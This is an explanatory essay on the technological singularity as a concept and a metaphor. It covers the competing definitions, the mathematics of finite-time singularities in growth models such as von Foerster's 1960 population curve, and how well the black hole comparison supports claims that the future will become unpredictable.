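# The technological singularity as a metaphor, and the claim that the future will become opaque to extrapolation

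## What people have meant by the technological singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed point in history at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that earlier ways of understanding events fail. Writers borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is, roughly, a point at which the usual description stops working. They have used it for several claims, any of which a person can accept while rejecting the others. Some writers mean that technology will keep accelerating, and others mean that machines will become more intelligent than humans. A third claim is that nobody who lives before the event can foresee what comes after it.

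The claim about foresight is usually that extrapolation will fail. To extrapolate is to predict by continuing a past trend or pattern. For example, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, and a forecaster can extrapolate from it by assuming that the doubling will continue for another decade. Someone who reasons that a transistor cannot shrink below the size of an atom is also predicting, but from a physical limit. Such reasoning can still work after a trend has ended.

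The trend that writers on the singularity most often extrapolate is exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, thought that science was growing this way, with knowledge doubling every ten to twenty years. The two ends of that range give very different forecasts. Over sixty years, knowledge would grow 64-fold if it doubled every ten years, but only eightfold if it doubled every twenty.

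Newcomers also need the term superintelligence, which Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, defined as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open whether the intellect runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or a human brain with extra circuitry, and whether it has conscious experiences.

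### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's paper

The earliest use of the word that writers usually cite is second-hand. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer who had died the year before, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster change in technology and ways of living. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the passage. The two men had the impression that this acceleration was leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which people could not go on living in the ways familiar to them. Ulam's sentence contains nothing about intelligent machines. Strictly, it contains nothing about prediction either, since people can foresee the end of a way of life.

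An older precedent does concern prediction. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell on "singular points", at which an imperceptible push decides which of two courses events will take. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and the spark that starts a forest fire. In his account, prediction becomes impossible at such a point because the deciding cause is too small to notice. This can happen without any acceleration or exceptional intelligence.

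I. J. Good, a British mathematician, supplied a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century. His argument has a gap, because a machine that designs better than any human can't necessarily design something better than itself, or better by enough to keep the process going. Even if the argument is sound, it concerns how fast capability would grow, and Good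 did not address whether anyone could foresee the results.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, brought the word and the mechanism together. In a 2001 interview reproduced in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the idea in print. In that piece he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, he said the prospect already troubled a number of science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than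 a century ahead, he wrote, a novelist needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Vinge also used the idea in a novel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). The guest editor of *Whole Earth Review* read it and later commissioned a magazine version of Vinge's next statement of the case, *Technological Singularity* (1993). In the introduction, the editor wrote of being haunted by Vinge's vision since reading the novel, and referred to a metaphorical "event horizon". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which no signal reaches an outside observer. Vinge's own paper of that year mentions neither event horizons nor black holes.

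Vinge presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. The link between person and computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He based the date largely on an extrapolation from the steady improvement of computer hardware.

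Animals adapt to new problems, the paper continues, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and they might create still more intelligent successors in still less time. Vinge called this a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The novelists, he wrote, now felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable near future.

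The claim that the future becomes opaque after the singularity has less support than the forecast of the singularity itself. When Vinge asked what would happen a month or two after the event, he said he had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. But he did not treat that future as completely opaque. Later in the same paper, he described minds that communicate at variable bandwidths and selves that can be copied, merged, enlarged or shrunk. He considered these essential features of the world after the singularity.

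Vinge insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and he thought that von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman minds there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", a picture he took from Gunther Stent's 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age*. In that future, engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, performance would level off, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also an end of progress. On Vinge's account, the hardware trend misleads forecasters in either case, because it flattens out or reaches a point past which it is little help in predicting what comes next.

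He also distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which would be a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which would differ in kind, as a human differs from a dog. He doubted that a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level would produce any human insight. He complained that most speculation assumed the weak kind, and believed that thinking about the strong kind would give the best guesses about the world after the singularity.

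### Three schools that share a word

By 2007 the claims had become so mixed up that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, set out to separate them. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research organisation then called the Singularity Institute, he distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

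The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that technological change feeds on itself and therefore speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. According to the school, people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives. The strong claim adds that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for his growth curves, as an advocate.

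The Event Horizon school, represented by Vinge, holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that technology will soon improve on human intelligence itself. Its core claim is that the resulting future will differ in kind from the present and be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, because one must be at least as intelligent to know what it will do. This claim rests on a comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose moves can be predicted only by someone who plays at its level.

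The Intelligence Explosion is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky counted himself among its advocates. Intelligence is the source of technology, so if technology can improve intelligence, each gain helps to produce the next. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to about ten in all before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred, and the process continues until something outside it, such as a physical limit, stops it. Good's version lacked the premise that the average exceeds one, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee it.

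Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. He asked his readers to imagine someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law past the creation of smarter-than-human AI. If that AI arrives in 2040, the forecaster assumes another 59 years of doubling every two years and concludes that chips will have improved several hundred million times over. A believer in the strong Event Horizon claim must object that nobody can outguess smarter-than-human minds. A believer in the strong Intelligence Explosion claim must object that the doubling time will not stay at two years once chip designers think at the speed of transistors. The two believers also disagree with each other, because the second predicts that progress will surge until it meets physical limits, and the Event Horizon school holds that nothing about that period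 can be predicted.

Individual writers fit these schools less neatly than the scheme suggests. Yudkowsky treated unpredictability as the original meaning of the term and credited it to Vinge, but in his 1993 paper Vinge quotes Good at length and shares his expectation of an intelligence explosion. Still, the scheme shows that evidence for one strong claim can be evidence against another. For example, a long run of accurate extrapolations would support the first school's claim and count against the second's.

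### Nine meanings, and the ones about prediction

Three years later, Anders Sandberg compiled a longer list of nine meanings from the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He noted that many writers, including Vinge, combine several of them.

| Meaning | What the word picks out |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic growth and social change linked to it |
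| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of technology that is better still |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | The creation of minds smarter than human ones |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge and experience |
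| Phase transition | A shift to new forms of organisation, for instance when artificial minds succeed humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both pay-offs and instability until a crisis, after which the dynamics must be different |
| Inflexion point | The moment at which growth along an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and begins to slow |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite within a finite time |

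Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible. He added that a singularity in most of these senses might be local or global, and might happen on the timescale of computers or of history.

Only the prediction horizon makes unpredictability part of the definition. (Forecasters also use the phrase for the longest lead time at which their forecasts still beat a simple guess, whereas Sandberg's horizon is a point in history.) The complexity disaster comes close, because a crisis that changes the dynamics would invalidate any forecast that assumed the old ones. An inflexion point misleads only people who extrapolate carelessly. Someone who knows that growth is following an S-shaped curve expects it to slow, although the date of the turn may be hard to predict.

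Sandberg's definition of the prediction horizon also offers two alternative causes, rapid change and superhuman intelligence. Rapid change might make forecasts fail because each new technology alters the conditions under which people develop and use the next. Superhuman intelligence might make them fail because forecasters cannot work out what a better mind will decide. Vinge made much the same distinction in the interview that SF Dictionary reproduces. He read von Neumann as saying that progress itself would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable, whereas Vinge's own fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than humans. The two causes need separate arguments, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

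### Speed, superintelligence and unpredictability

Sandberg credited the broad grouping of these meanings to a comment Bostrom wrote in 1998 for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The economist Robin Hanson organised this exchange because conversations about the singularity seldom stayed on one topic long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and an open debate ran on a mailing list for two weeks that September.

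Bostrom's *Singularity and Predictability* distinguished three possible meanings of "singularity". Verticality is the claim that technological development will become so fast that its curve on a graph is almost vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that minds greater than human ones will exist. Unpredictability is the claim that people before the event cannot know what will follow it. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, we should say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had been wrong about it. He granted that this was a question about words, but thought it worth settling so that people would not misunderstand one another.

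Suppose, as an example of the case he had in mind, that a laboratory builds a superintelligence and a century's worth of engineering then takes a year. Verticality and superintelligence both hold, but people might still have known a good deal beforehand. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) reprints passages in which Bostrom suggested that if several independent agents were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. He also suggested that the people who create a superintelligence could influence its values, and that those values, backed by advanced technology, would then determine what the world looked like. Anyone who knew the values would therefore know something about the outcome. Either suggestion may be wrong; the makers might, for example, fail to give the machine the values they intended. But the suggestions only have to be possible to show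 that fast progress and superintelligence do not entail unpredictability. Unpredictability does not require fast progress or superior minds either, as Maxwell's balanced rock shows.

Bostrom also saw that unpredictability is by far the strongest of the three claims. It implies that people cannot know what the world will be like after the singularity, not just that they know little about it now. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to bring the singularity about in a desirable way, because nobody could tell where any present action would lead.

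Vinge had put the claim in very strong terms. Wired's *Singular Visionary* (1995) gives his reason for choosing the word: "Things are completely unknowable beyond that point." When questioned, he claimed less. His September 1998 reply in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998) reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress under it would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) describe what lies beyond the singularity as intrinsically less knowable or predictable than what came before. Planners can still work with a future that is harder to understand than the past, but not with one that is completely unknowable. People who cite Vinge for the opacity of the future may be citing either position.

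Some later authors have dropped unpredictability from the definition. In "Past developments and present capabilities," the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under the word. The philosophical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides a singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Critics could refute this claim about growth and still leave open whether anyone can foresee the next fifty years.

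## Why exponential growth has no singularity and hyperbolic growth does

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value. The function 1/(50 − t) has one at t = 50. It grows without limit as t approaches 50, and at 50 it is undefined because the denominator is zero. If t stands for years and the function for the level of some technology, year 50 is a singularity in the literal sense. Some growth formulas contain such a date, but the exponential growth that writers on the technological singularity most often extrapolate does not.

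### Two growth equations

Exponential growth follows the equation dx/dt = kx, which means that a quantity x grows at a speed equal to its size multiplied by a constant k. If k is 0.02 a year, x grows at 2% a year whatever its size and doubles about every 35 years. Its value is finite at any date, however distant.

A small change to the equation produces an infinity. Let dx/dt = kx^(1+ε), where ε (epsilon) is any number above zero. The percentage growth rate is now kx^ε, so it rises as x gets larger. This is hyperbolic growth. To find the date of the infinity, put everything that contains x on one side, which gives x^−(1+ε) dx = k dt, and integrate from the starting size x0 at time zero. The result is:

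x^−ε = x0^−ε − εkt

The left side is 1 divided by x^ε, so it shrinks towards zero as x grows. The right side falls steadily with time, and it reaches zero at

t* = 1/(εk·x0^ε).

At t* the formula gives an infinite x, and mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Suppose x0 is 1, k is 0.02 a year and ε is 1. Then t* is year 50. The hyperbolic curve reaches 2 in year 25, 5 in year 40 and 50 in year 49, whereas exponential growth at 2% reaches only about 2.7 by year 50. The first doubling on the hyperbolic curve takes 25 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. These intervals add up to 50 years, so infinitely many doublings happen before then. With a smaller ε, the curve still goes to infinity, but later. If ε is 0.1, t* is year 500.

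Economists have tended to avoid such equations. Sandberg describes two economists who considered a history of knowledge plausible only if there is no finite date at which knowledge becomes infinite or starts from zero. In the simple model they studied, only exponential growth meets both conditions. Sandberg objects that a simplified model need not hold for all time, and that a model that reaches infinity may still describe the present well.

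Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the singularity, but his law of accelerating returns has no mathematical singularity. It gives growth that is faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic. In his model, knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, which by itself gives exponential growth. He then assumes that the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, so the percentage growth rate rises by a constant percentage each year. If growth starts at 2% a year and that rate rises by 5% a year, x grows about 88-fold in 50 years and by a factor of about 4 × 10^25 in 100 years. Such growth is physically impossible, but x remains finite at every date.

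Sandberg asked why resources in Kurzweil's model should grow independently of knowledge. If greater knowledge also increased resources, the model would have a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil tentatively ruled out such growth because he thought infinite information unlikely. A small change in the growth law can decide whether there is a singularity. If the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to 1 + log x, x stays finite forever, but if it is proportional to 1 + (log x)², x becomes infinite in finite time. Historical data are unlikely to be good enough for a forecaster to determine which of the two is right.

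### What an infinity in a formula means

The physicist Richard Jones used this mathematics to criticize the term "singularity" in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, on the blog Soft Machines. He pointed out that Moore's law is exponential and therefore has no singular point. Engineers who make a machine 20% better every year will never make it infinitely good. To reach a singularity, they would have to keep raising the percentage. Jones thought this could happen for a time, since faster computers help people design better processors. But the remaining problems also get harder as components shrink, and it is unclear whether the tools improve faster than the difficulty increases. He noted that in the Industrial Revolution the rate of change rose and then settled at a higher level.

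Jones also denied that technology is a single quantity. The growth equations describe a single variable, x, but no obvious number combines transistors, crop yields and the speed of passenger aircraft, which has hardly changed since the 1960s. Anyone who builds an index has to choose weights, and that choice affects whether the curve bends upwards. This objection is strong against claims about "technology" in general, but weaker against claims about something people can count, such as the number of humans alive.

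Jones's other criticism came from his own field, polymer physics. The physicist Sam Edwards described a polymer molecule as a line that wiggles at every scale. His theory works very well at scales larger than an atom, but it produces infinities that physicists have to work around. They arise because a real molecule is made of atoms, so its wiggles stop at some small scale. Jones interprets the infinities in other physical theories, including the one at the centre of a black hole, as signs that a theory is being applied outside the range where it works. On this view, a formula for technological growth that becomes infinite in 2045 leaves out something that will matter before then.

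Sandberg agrees that nothing real becomes infinite, but he concludes that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", quoting a 2001 paper by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette. They compared such transitions to the failure of materials, where damage can accelerate along a curve that heads for infinity until the material breaks. They fitted similar curves to world population, economic output and financial data, and concluded that the present era would end irreversibly.

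Sandberg reviews a study of cities that shows what such a transition might look like. Wealth creation and innovation rise faster than a city's population, so the growth equation has a finite-time singularity. The researchers did not expect any city to reach it, because resources run short first. The city then shrinks unless an innovation eases the shortage and starts a new growth curve. Each new curve leaves less time before the next crisis.

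If Johansen and Sornette are right, the date of the infinity is useful even though the infinity is not real, because the old pattern must end by then. The date doesn't show how much earlier the pattern will end or what will replace it.

### The population curve that became infinite on 13 November 2026

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students published *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science* about human population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they crowd one another, and then their population growth slows. Von Foerster and his students hypothesized that people differ because they can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and grow at a higher percentage rate.

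The three collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ almost to their own day, left out those that seemed to copy one another, and fitted this curve:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula is the hyperbolic equation with ε close to 1, and the population estimates differed from it by a root mean square of about 7%. The bracket reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, this was also von Foerster's 115th birthday, and he probably chose the exact day as a joke. The margin of error in von Foerster's paper was five and a half years either way.

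"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also applies the formula to the past, where it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper explains that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. It is more confident about the future because the extrapolation goes "only 4 percent" beyond the last observation. That is 4 percent of the time since year zero, or 68 years, during which the formula takes the population from 2.7 billion to infinity.

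| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3.97 billion | 4.41 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | a little over 6 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion |
| Mid-2024 | 76 billion | 8.2 billion |

The curve predicted population well for a generation, and its errors were underestimates. The demographer Harold Dorn had written in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). But in 1987 Umpleby published a letter in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell behind the forecasts in about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

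The formula failed because of a much earlier change in the growth rate. World population growth peaked in 1963 at about 2.3% a year and had fallen to about 0.9% by 2023, according to figures in *Es ist soweit! Laut Science Magazine* (2026), from EIKE, a German climate-sceptic group. The formula requires the rate to keep rising, from about 1.6% in 1963 to about 26% in 2023. Growth in 1963 was faster than the formula required, and the extra population this produced hid the slowdown for thirty years. A forecaster who followed the growth rate could have seen it falling decades before the totals showed a problem in the 1990s.

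The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science for *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Cohen added that nobody knew at the time that the peak had come.

Some critics knew in the 1960s that the curve had to fail. According to The Week, citing *Science*, demographers objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby needs to develop. On the fitted curve, each doubling takes half the time left before the curve reaches infinity, so the curve breaks this limit from about the spring of 2025. The demographers argued from biology and needed no population data. Their argument proved that the pattern would end by then, though it couldn't show that the end was only three years away.

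The forecast fails even with its wide margin of error. Moving the infinity to the late end of the margin, in 2032, without changing the rest of the formula still gives about 23 billion people for mid-2024. The margin also assumes that the shape of the curve is right. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with a slightly different exponent, and an infinity around 2100, fits the estimates reasonably well too. The two thousand years of steady acceleration may also be partly an illusion. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found slow exponential growth at first, with hyperbolic growth starting only around 1700. He put the infinity of the hyperbolic growth at 2030.

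Von Foerster probably did not believe in the infinity. *Time* magazine reported this in 1960 and suggested that he wanted to draw attention to the consequences of unchecked growth. But he had trained as a magician, and MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes how he never broke character, defending the article in repeated letters to *Science*. The paper forecasts only that population will approach infinity if it keeps growing as it has for two millennia. Von Foerster and his co-authors wanted people to prevent this by roughly halving the birth rate. MacEachern puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half that of 1960, although the worldwide control mechanism they imagined, a "peoplo-stat", was never created.

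The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung, finds nothing wrong with the mathematics but thinks it was a mistake to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law. Researchers who met in Vienna in November 2026 to mark the predicted doomsday discussed whether warnings of catastrophe can help prevent it. *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that many attendees were also thinking about a singularity in AI.

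The case partly supports Johansen and Sornette. Population growth did change regime before the date at which the curve reaches infinity, as they would expect. But nobody could have predicted from the curve that the change would come more than sixty years before that date, or that it would bring slower growth and smaller families.

### Economic output and machine researchers

Population may be the wrong quantity to watch. The economist Michael Kremer explained its past acceleration with a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and extra output feeds more people, as long as most people live at subsistence. Written as equations, the loop makes population grow in proportion to its own square, which is hyperbolic growth with ε equal to 1. The loop broke when more output no longer led to more people. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) said that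 the resulting slowdown had cancelled the singularity, but he also suggested that AI could revive it, because AI might turn money into researchers without population growth.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic equation to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. He added random shocks, so the model gave a range of possible paths, and the median path became infinite in 2047. Roodman, who did not expect infinite output, took the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable over the long run and might surge or collapse.

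His evidence is not fully independent of von Foerster's, because estimates of ancient output rest largely on estimates of ancient population. Sandberg reports that Hanson found a few phases of exponential growth fit two million years of output better than a hyperbola did. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Growth speeds up suddenly between phases, and on Hanson's account another jump could come this century. But the growth rate is constant within each phase, so his curve never reaches infinity and has no date at which it must break down.

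In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption of accelerating growth. One of his arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also argues that bottlenecks limit growth. If a research project is half thinking and half physical experiments, a machine that thinks infinitely fast only makes the project twice as fast. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest, steady gains in performance.

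One possible answer to the first argument is a model that Sandberg reviews, in which the speed of research depends on the stock of ideas raised to a power θ and on research capital, such as computers, raised to a power β. If θ is 0.6, ideas are getting harder to find, and ideas alone would never produce an infinity. But capital grows along with ideas, so the two powers add up. If β is 0.5, their sum is 1.1, which is above 1, so the model has a finite-time singularity even with a fixed number of people. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, if machines do enough of the research.

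The dispute then depends on the value of β, and Thorstad's bottlenecks matter again because slow experiments keep β low. The history of human research is a poor guide to β, since in the past computers helped researchers rather than replacing them. Physical limits rule out the infinity, but growth could speed up enormously before it reaches them. Thorstad's opponents need acceleration that lasts until machines far exceed human ability, and a sum of 1.1 this decade does not guarantee 1.1 in the next.

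### Infinity and unpredictability

These infinities do not by themselves make anything unpredictable. In the worked example, anyone who knows the equation can calculate x even in the last second before year 50. While a hyperbolic formula holds, its predictions are as exact as those of an exponential one, and it also gives a date by which it must fail. It cannot be used to predict what happens after it fails, but the same is true of an exponential formula once its trend breaks.

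In practice, forecasts of size become useless shortly before the singularity, even if the equation is perfectly right, because forecasters never know the constants exactly. Suppose that k in the example is really 0.0196 instead of 0.02. The infinity moves from year 50 to just past year 51. The forecast for year 25 is too high by only 2%, but the forecast for year 49 is 50 when the true figure is about 25.3. The forecaster still knows the date of the singularity to within about a year.

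A system can also be unpredictable when none of its quantities become infinite. Meteorologists' equations give finite temperatures for every day of next year, but nobody can say whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months from now, because small errors in today's measurements compound.

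## How well the comparison with a black hole fits, and what it does to readers

A metaphor is useful when relations from the familiar case also hold in the new one, when it leads to few false conclusions, and when it helps people act better. Physics teachers, for example, compare an electric current to water in a pipe. A student who knows that a narrow pipe lets less water through can work out that a thin wire carries less current. The comparison could also lead a student to expect a cut wire to leak, but few students make that mistake.

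Most readers know very little about black holes, which makes Vinge's comparison with the centre of one less helpful. Writers also tend to confuse a black hole's singularity with its event horizon, and only the horizon hides anything.

### The singularity and the event horizon

A black hole is a region from which nothing can escape, not even light. Its edge is called the event horizon. A black hole forms when a very massive star dies and gravity crushes its core. The physicist John Preskill (1993) writes that, according to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, anyone who enters will inevitably reach the singularity. There the theory can no longer predict what will happen.

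Physicists have found the singularity harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes it as a breakdown in the structure of space and time, and the most widely accepted definition concerns paths through spacetime that come to an end. If an astronaut drifted through ordinary space with a watch, the watch could tick forever. In a spacetime with a singularity, there is at least one path on which the watch would reach a final reading, because no space or time lies ahead. Gravity may grow without limit along such a path, but the definition doesn't require it.

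This definition doesn't depend on what people elsewhere can see. In *The event horizon's involved, but the singularity is committed*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why a clump of matter dense enough to trap light should also be dense enough to create a singularity, a question that makes sense only because trapping light and creating a singularity are different things.

The link with prediction comes mainly from the physicist Stephen Hawking. In *The Singularity*, a chapter of his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*, Stewart Brand quotes Hawking's remark that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". In classical physics, people outside the black hole can ignore this breakdown, because no signal from the singularity can reach them and upset their forecasts. An astronomer can predict how a star will orbit a black hole without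 knowing anything about the inside except its mass, spin and charge.

Hawking (1976) argued that quantum physics removes this protection. A black hole slowly gives off particles and evaporates, and an outside observer knows only a few facts about it, such as its mass. Under what he called a "principle of ignorance", the hole is equally likely to emit any arrangement of particles that fits those facts, so even someone who knew everything about the original star could predict only the probabilities of what would come out. Hawking thought this limit added to the usual quantum uncertainty and that a better theory would not remove it. He submitted the paper as "The Breakdown of Physics in Gravitational Collapse", but it appeared with "Predictability" in place of "Physics". He later conceded that information about the star might escape after all.

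Even in its original form, Hawking's claim left the observer with known totals and exact probabilities. A writer who cites it to show that the future will be completely unknowable therefore claims more than Hawking did.

The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, agrees with Jones that an infinity shows where a theory has been pushed too far, and gives the atom as an example. Physicists once pictured an electron circling the nucleus as a planet circles the Sun. According to their equations, the electron would lose energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, where the attraction would be infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, rather than that atoms collapse, and over a few decades they replaced it with quantum theory.

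Vinge also thought that people would need new models after the singularity, but in his novels, as Brand quotes them, he added that those models would be "beyond our intelligence". The physics of black holes doesn't support that addition. General relativity fails at a singularity however clever the physicist is, and a physicist with a better theory might succeed. Vinge needs a separate argument about minds to show that the future after a singularity is opaque.

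### Which features carry over to history

Five features of a black hole might apply to history, with very different success.

| Black hole | History | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp boundary: the horizon has an exact position | Forecasts work up to a certain date and fail after it | Poor: forecasts usually get worse by degrees, and sooner for some questions than for others |
| No return: whatever crosses the horizon stays inside | People cannot go back to their earlier way of life | Partial: some changes are permanent, but people may be able to avoid them |
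| No information from beyond: no signal gets out | Nobody beforehand can observe what comes afterwards | True of every future date, including tomorrow |
| Infinite values: some quantities may grow without limit | Technology or knowledge becomes infinite | Poor: only some growth formulas contain an infinity, and nothing real reaches it |
| Dependence on the observer: the view differs from near and far | The same change looks different to insiders and outsiders | Good |

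A physicist outside a black hole can calculate what will happen to an astronaut for some time after she crosses the event horizon, although the physicist will never see it. Forecasters also work without signals from the future. An astronomer, for example, predicts next year's eclipse from the present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. The lack of information from beyond an event horizon therefore gives no support to Vinge's claim that prediction will fail.

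Ray Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, similarly said that his metaphor had always referred to the event horizon and not to a point of infinity. He argued that just as people can infer what conditions are like inside a black hole, they can make meaningful statements about the world after the technological singularity, even if seeing past it is difficult. His reply answers the complaint that exponential growth never becomes infinite, but it gives up the claim that the future is unknowable, which had made the comparison striking.

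People who live before a great change can also influence what follows it, much as an astronaut outside a black hole can drop a probe into it. They can pass laws, build institutions and design machines that will still exist afterwards. Nothing inside a black hole has to deal with what is outside, but one contributor to Hanson's 1998 exchange on Vinge's idea said that a small group that advanced beyond everyone else's view would still need physical resources and would still have to deal with the rest of humanity.

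The metaphor can also make the technological singularity seem inevitable. A spacecraft inside a black hole's horizon cannot avoid the singularity, but one outside can orbit indefinitely. Whether humanity has already crossed the equivalent horizon depends on technology and politics, and writers who use the metaphor without saying which side humanity is on are assuming an answer.

Hanson disputed the sharp boundary. He saw no horizon beyond which he could see nothing, and thought that vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". This description fits most forecasts. A demographer can estimate how many seventy-year-olds a country will have in thirty years, because those people are already forty, but may have no idea which party will govern the country in ten.

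### The horizon that recedes

In a short note, *The event horizon is near*, the mathematician and computer scientist Geoffrey Irving proposed an event horizon as a better comparison than a singularity for what Kurzweil had described. An event horizon is a surface beyond which people can know nothing, and nothing infinite has to happen there. It looks like a singularity from a fixed position outside, but an observer who is falling in always sees it further down.

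Irving joked that anyone who gets near a real event horizon is torn apart. This is true only of small black holes, whose gravity pulls much harder on the feet than on the head. For a black hole ten times as heavy as the Sun, the difference at the horizon is about 20 million times the Earth's gravity. For the one at the centre of our galaxy, which is about four million times as heavy as the Sun, it is around a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity. According to general relativity, an astronaut crossing the larger black hole's horizon would notice nothing special, but she would live for at most about a minute afterwards.

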